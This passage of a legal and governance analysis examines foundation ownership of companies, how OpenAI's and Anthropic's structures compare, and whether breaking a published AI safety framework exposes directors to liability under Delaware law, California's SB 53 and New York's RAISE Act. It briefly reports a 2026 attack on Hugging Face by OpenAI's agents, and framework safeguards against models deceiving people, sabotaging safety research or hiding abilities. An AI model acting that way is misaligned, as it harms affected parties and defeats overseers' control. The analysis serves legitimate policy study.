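These results show a pattern but do not prove that foundation ownership caused it. Founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is healthy. A company whose owner is barred from selling it is also unlikely to disappear in a takeover, so some of the longer survival may come from the ban on selling rather than from better management. Foundation-owned companies replace managers less often, which could reflect patience or weak supervision. Thomsen and his colleagues write only that their evidence "supports the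 hypothesis" that ownership influences how far ahead companies look.

Evidence from other countries is similar. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews studies from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, and calls the model financially sustainable and socially responsive. It adds that success depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted". A study of 28 countries, described in IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, found that foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings combine many measures, so a company could score well without making its most dangerous product safer.

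Foundations also pay for some of the research. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer Carlsberg, supports a project described in its *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*. The project will match foundation-owned companies around the world with similar companies that have other owners. Matching should make the comparison fairer, although it cannot adjust for unmeasured differences, such as a founder's character.

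The larger problem for AI safety is that the studies measure survival, patient investment and profit. An AI company could do well on all three and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon. The research gives fairly good reason to expect a foundation to remain a stable owner, but very little evidence about whether it will insist on a costly precaution.

### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI's structure is closer to Novo Nordisk's than to Bosch's, because a foundation with about a quarter of the capital chooses the directors. It is weaker than the Danish model in two important ways:

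| | Novo Nordisk | Bosch | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's share of the capital | 28.1% | About 94% | 26% in October 2025 |
| Who controls the company | The Foundation, with 77.3% of the votes | The Industrietreuhand, with most of the votes | The Foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Can the charity give up control? | No, unless the authority lets it change its articles | It has already transferred its votes | Yes, if its board decides to |
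| Separation between charity and company | One person chairs both boards | Separate bodies handle charity and voting | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards |
| Main public supervisor | A specialist authority | The tax office | Two attorneys general |

The first weakness is that OpenAI's Foundation can surrender control unless an attorney general gets a court to stop it. In Denmark, a change to the articles has no effect without official permission. A similar rule would require the Foundation to get permission, rather than requiring an attorney general to go to court. California and Delaware could have asked for such a rule in 2025.

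The second is the overlap between the boards. Novo Nordisk's boards overlap somewhat, but the Foundation and the company were separate enough in 2025 to disagree openly, and the Foundation could replace seven directors without dismissing most of its own board. OpenAI's boards share most of their members, so they are not as separate.

A specialist supervisor would help with both problems, since its staff would know how foundations work and would not also have to prosecute crimes or run for re-election. They might still know nothing about AI. The Danish Business Authority can tell whether a loan to a founder was unlawful, but, like an attorney general, it would need outside experts to judge whether a model's safeguards were adequate.

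Foundation supervisors have never had to judge whether Novo Nordisk's drugs are safe enough to sell, because medicines regulators, who have their own scientists and can refuse approval, make that decision. The company's good record as a foundation-owned business therefore reflects a system in which regulators handle product safety. A foundation that controls an AI company has a much harder job if there is no such regulator.

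## Does breaking a published safety framework break the legal purpose?

No US agency approves AI models the way regulators approve drugs, so the most detailed safety standards for OpenAI and Anthropic are the ones the companies wrote themselves. Breaking those standards does not automatically breach a charitable purpose or a benefit corporation's duties. But since January 2026 California has required large developers to follow their published frameworks, and directors who knowingly break one risk losing most of the protection Delaware law gives them.

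Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has filters that reliably block requests for that help. Tests show that a new model could provide it, and the filters aren't ready. A rival then launches a similar model. The developer's board reads the test results and votes to release its own model anyway because it does not want to fall behind.

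### What the current frameworks promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rules out deploying a model at the High threshold without adequate safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework, its legal-compliance document, OpenAI promises that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented".

That resembles the promise in the example, except that OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers of biological risk, and a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats falls in the middle tier. OpenAI uses "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a tier. It then considers the tiers when judging the remaining risk, so reaching the middle tier does not by itself block a release.

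Anthropic has loosened its promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the original policy, Anthropic would have paused development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company expects to do "regardless of what any other company does" from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans still include filters against novice weapon-makers, because it promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections. Releasing the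 model in the example would therefore break Anthropic's policy too.

### A charity's directors

Paragraph 5 of the memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) requires the OpenAI Foundation's directors to "act in support and furtherance of the Mission". To win a case over the release, an attorney general would have to show that the directors did not honestly believe it served the mission, were grossly careless, or had a conflict of interest.

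The framework would help prove this. OpenAI opens both of its frameworks by stating its mission, and continues, "To pursue that mission, we are committed to safely developing and deploying" AI. An attorney general could argue that the thresholds are OpenAI's own account of what the mission requires. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee would also have to explain why it allowed the release, since the memorandum lets the committee be stricter than the thresholds but does not mention approving a release that the thresholds forbid.

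The directors' best defence is that the rival's model had already created the danger, so holding back OpenAI's would have protected nobody. The attorney general could test this factual claim. If the rival's model had working filters and OpenAI's did not, a criminal would prefer OpenAI's. Directors who never asked about the difference would struggle to show that they had taken care.

If they had asked and recorded a serious discussion, they would probably win. The attorney general's best hope would be documents showing that they invented the argument afterwards. Even then, a settlement that brought in new directors might be more likely than a judgment.

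### OpenAI Group's safety-only clause

OpenAI Group's directors must follow a stricter rule, because the company's certificate allows them to consider only the mission in safety decisions. An attorney general would have to prove only that the directors gave weight to something other than the mission, not that the release was bad for humanity. In the example, the directors' own reason for the release is evidence that they did.

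They would answer that they worried about falling behind only because it would harm the mission, which the clause seems to permit. Meeting minutes about losing business customers would weaken that defence, but minutes about drawing users away from a less safe product would support it.

If the framework were only company policy, this clause would give a plaintiff a better chance than the other three duties. Courts often decide what motivated a board, and they do that much better than they judge whether a model is dangerous. A judge could also order the directors to decide again, considering only the mission, without telling them what to decide. But somebody must first get the documents and bring the case. The Foundation could act most easily, but most of its directors also sit on the board they would be acting against.

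### Anthropic's balancing duty

A stockholder's suit against Anthropic's directors over the release in the example would almost certainly fail. The stockholder would have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or made a choice that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. The directors in the example had read the test results. They would not need to argue that the release served the public, because they are allowed to give weight to profit.

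The stockholder would have a slightly better case if the board had also skipped a required step. Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report, the company's regular assessment of the dangers of its models, when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Such an analysis argues that a model adds relatively little danger, given the models that other developers have. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give the final approval.

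This rule gives the trustees a say beyond their power to elect directors. It may not help in time, though, because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. The board can also change the rule after consulting the Trust. If the directors ignored the rule, the trustees would do better to replace them than to wait for a stockholder to sue.

### The duty to monitor

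Under *Caremark*, a 1996 decision, directors of Delaware companies must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. Directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any system for reporting such risks to them, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to oversee it. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, calls the second type a "Red Flags" claim.

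*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made this duty more demanding. Three people died in a listeria outbreak traced to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, and a stockholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that when a risk is "mission-critical", the board itself must oversee it and cannot depend on whatever managers choose to report.

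Dangerous capabilities are surely a risk of this kind for an AI developer. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that boards of companies that use AI to improve AI already face possible claims under *Caremark*. Directors can comply without mastering machine learning, but they have to understand where AI systems matter to the company's risks (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

But the plaintiff must prove bad faith, which CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes as a sustained or systematic failure of oversight or a conscious disregard of red flags. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* calls such claims "notoriously difficult to litigate".

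The example is a poor fit for this duty because the monitoring worked. The test results reached the directors, who discussed them and made a decision. They would say they considered the warning and disagreed with it, which is different from ignoring it. If the framework were only company policy, a court would probably see the release as a risky business decision and dismiss the case.

### Changing the facts

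If the board had amended the framework the day before the release, the release would not have breached it. Both companies' procedures allow this. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to its Frontier Governance Framework. The company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and publishes them within 30 days, so the public might learn about the weaker rule only after the model's release. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy in consultation with the Trust, and the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

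An amendment would not end a case about OpenAI's mission. Removing a safeguard is itself a decision about safety, so the Foundation's directors would have to believe that it served the mission, and the safety-only clause would prevent the Group's directors from removing one for money. The timing would matter as evidence. If safety staff had proposed the change months earlier, it would look like learning from experience, but if managers drafted it after the rival's launch, it would look like an excuse. Anthropic's directors would face even less legal risk after an amendment than before.

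The board might instead rely on an escape clause about competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not increase. In the example, this would help only if the rival's safeguards were poor. The directors would need evidence about the rival's model and about how much danger their own would add. If they used the clause without asking for this evidence, they would look careless or insincere.

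The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for California, has no express exception for when competitors release similar models. A release could therefore comply with the Preparedness Framework and still violate the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI could reply that its model's remaining risk becomes more acceptable once a similar model is available elsewhere, and the word "acceptable" is vague enough to allow that argument.

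Anthropic's commitments about competitors cover a different danger. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
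- If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.
- If a competitor has such a model and weak safety measures, Anthropic makes no specific promise to delay, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

A rival's recklessness can therefore free Anthropic from a promise that would otherwise bind it. Anthropic's reason is that if responsible companies stopped on their own, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That may be right, but because the promise depends on what rivals do, a stockholder could rarely prove a breach without detailed knowledge of several companies' unreleased models.

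The duty to monitor matters much more if managers release the model and the board never hears that they broke the framework. The directors have then made no decision that a court could test against the mission or the balancing duty, and a plaintiff would ask why nobody told them. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* reports that the allegations in a case against Boeing's directors centred on the lack of a formal system for monitoring safety and of regular safety reports to the board.

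Anthropic has such a system on paper. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. The company must also promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. OpenAI has its Safety and Security Committee. These arrangements would probably defeat a claim that no system existed. But Morrison Foerster also cites a recent decision about the credit-reporting company TransUnion, which shows that directors can still face liability if they set up a reporting system and then, in bad faith, fail to follow up on what it reveals.

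Each incident also makes it harder for directors to plead ignorance. After the losses of control that the California Attorney General alleges, OpenAI's directors could hardly claim they had no reason to check whether managers were following the safety rules. A manager who hid a breach from the board might also be liable, because a case about McDonald's extended the duty to monitor to officers within their own areas of responsibility.

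OpenAI's directors could also argue that staying at the frontier serves the mission. This is probably the Foundation's strongest defence, since OpenAI has made the argument publicly for years and a court cannot easily disprove it. But the argument would justify almost any release. OpenAI also already had rivals when it wrote its thresholds, so a judge could reasonably ask what the board had learned since then. Anthropic's directors would hardly need the argument, and it would not protect either board if the release was illegal.

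### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids misleading statements about whether they are complying (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). An official analysis for the California Legislature lists a civil penalty for a large developer that "fails to comply with its own AI framework".

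New York's RAISE Act will create a similar duty in January 2027. Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York and California use the same revenue test to define a large developer.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
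|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must follow a published framework | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general and the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the California maximum and adds that the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. Both states reduced their penalties to reach these figures. New York had originally planned up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. However, New York has also given its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*,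 2026), so the department might eventually require more of developers than California does.

SB 53 lets the developer choose how strict its framework is. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and do not violate it. A company may also change the plan as needed. The law is therefore better at catching a careless company than one that deliberately departs from its mission, because a board can usually avoid breaking SB 53 by amending its framework before a release.

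A plaintiff must also identify the right document. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. It later published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. Breaking either company's better-known policy may therefore not be illegal unless the compliance document contains the same promise.

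The example concerns a public release, which these documents clearly cover. Whether they cover testing is less clear, since OpenAI's document covers models used internally only in some cases. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). California's November suit over the attack relies on laws other than SB 53.

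### Why a knowing violation is different

A $1 million fine would not deter a company that expects to earn billions from a model, but SB 53 could have a greater effect by changing the directors' own legal position.

Directors who depart from company policy are changing a decision they had the power to make, but they have no power to decide that the company will break the law. Delaware courts treat knowingly causing the company to do so as disloyal, even if the directors expect the violation to earn more than the fine.

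A board that knowingly approved an illegal release would therefore lose the protection of the business judgment rule. A certificate clause excusing directors from damages would not protect them either, because it does not cover disloyalty, as The D&O Diary notes. Anthropic's directors could not rely on section 365, Delaware's protection for balancing decisions, because weighing profit against the public interest does not permit them to break a statute. Since the claim would not be about balancing, a stockholder could probably bring it without owning $2 million in shares.

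In the same example, the general counsel might also warn the board that the model exceeds the risk level in the company's SB 53 framework and that releasing it would be illegal. If the directors released it anyway because the rival had launched, the claim against them would be about as strong as any Delaware law offers. An attorney general could also use the warning against the Foundation's directors if they had approved the release.

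General counsels rarely give such blunt warnings about frameworks this flexible. Delaware lets directors rely in good faith on advice from officers and experts, so if the counsel had said instead that the wording probably allowed the release, the directors would most likely keep their protection even if a court later disagreed.

The damages might also be small. A derivative suit compensates the company for its own losses, and a profitable release that led to a $1 million fine would have caused little or no loss. The damages could be much larger if the model contributed to a disaster for which the company had to pay.

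### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A real dispute in February 2026 came close to the example. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The framework required special safeguards against such models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53.

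Nolan reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had found no long-range autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

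Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI itself had said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests.

The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release appears to be public. It is therefore still unclear whether OpenAI broke the law.

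Even if breaking the framework did break the legal purpose, a suit against the directors would have been weak. The directors could have pointed to an internal expert group that supported the company's reading of the framework, so a plaintiff would have struggled to show that they knew about a violation. OpenAI has since published the Frontier Governance Framework, which does not contain the disputed requirement. A similar complaint today would have to rely on that document's more general promise to keep risk acceptable, or on OpenAI's statement that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices.

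### Evidence of the mission or a management tool

A framework is arguably the best evidence of what the mission requires, because the missions themselves specify so little. A judge cannot tell from the words "benefits all of humanity" whether a model needs better filters. The framework can help, because the company's own experts wrote it, usually before they knew which product it would delay. Attorneys general who argued that the mission requires safe deployment would need a standard for safety, and OpenAI would struggle to call its own standard unreasonable.

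The opposing view is that a framework is a management tool that a sensible company revises as it learns. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document" and has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Practice can also move ahead of the written rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue, while the company was still writing the framework that would require it.

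Some breaches are also trivial. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) found that it had completed one set of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that these lapses posed "minimal risk". It also concluded that it needed more flexible policies, which suggests that if every breach led to a lawsuit, companies might write vaguer promises and outsiders might know less about their safety practices.

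Published safety frameworks may already be too vague to give a court a precise standard, which would make a plaintiff's case harder. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical online post about the April 2025 version, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

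The management-tool view is right about deadlines and testing methods, but it is much less convincing about the release in the example. A company that misses a test date by three days has not contradicted its own view of what is dangerous. The board in the example released a model without filters even though its own experts had written that people could die without them. The board may have had a good reason to disagree, such as new evidence that the test was wrong. A rival's launch is not such evidence, so a court should expect the directors to explain why that launch made their own model safer to release.
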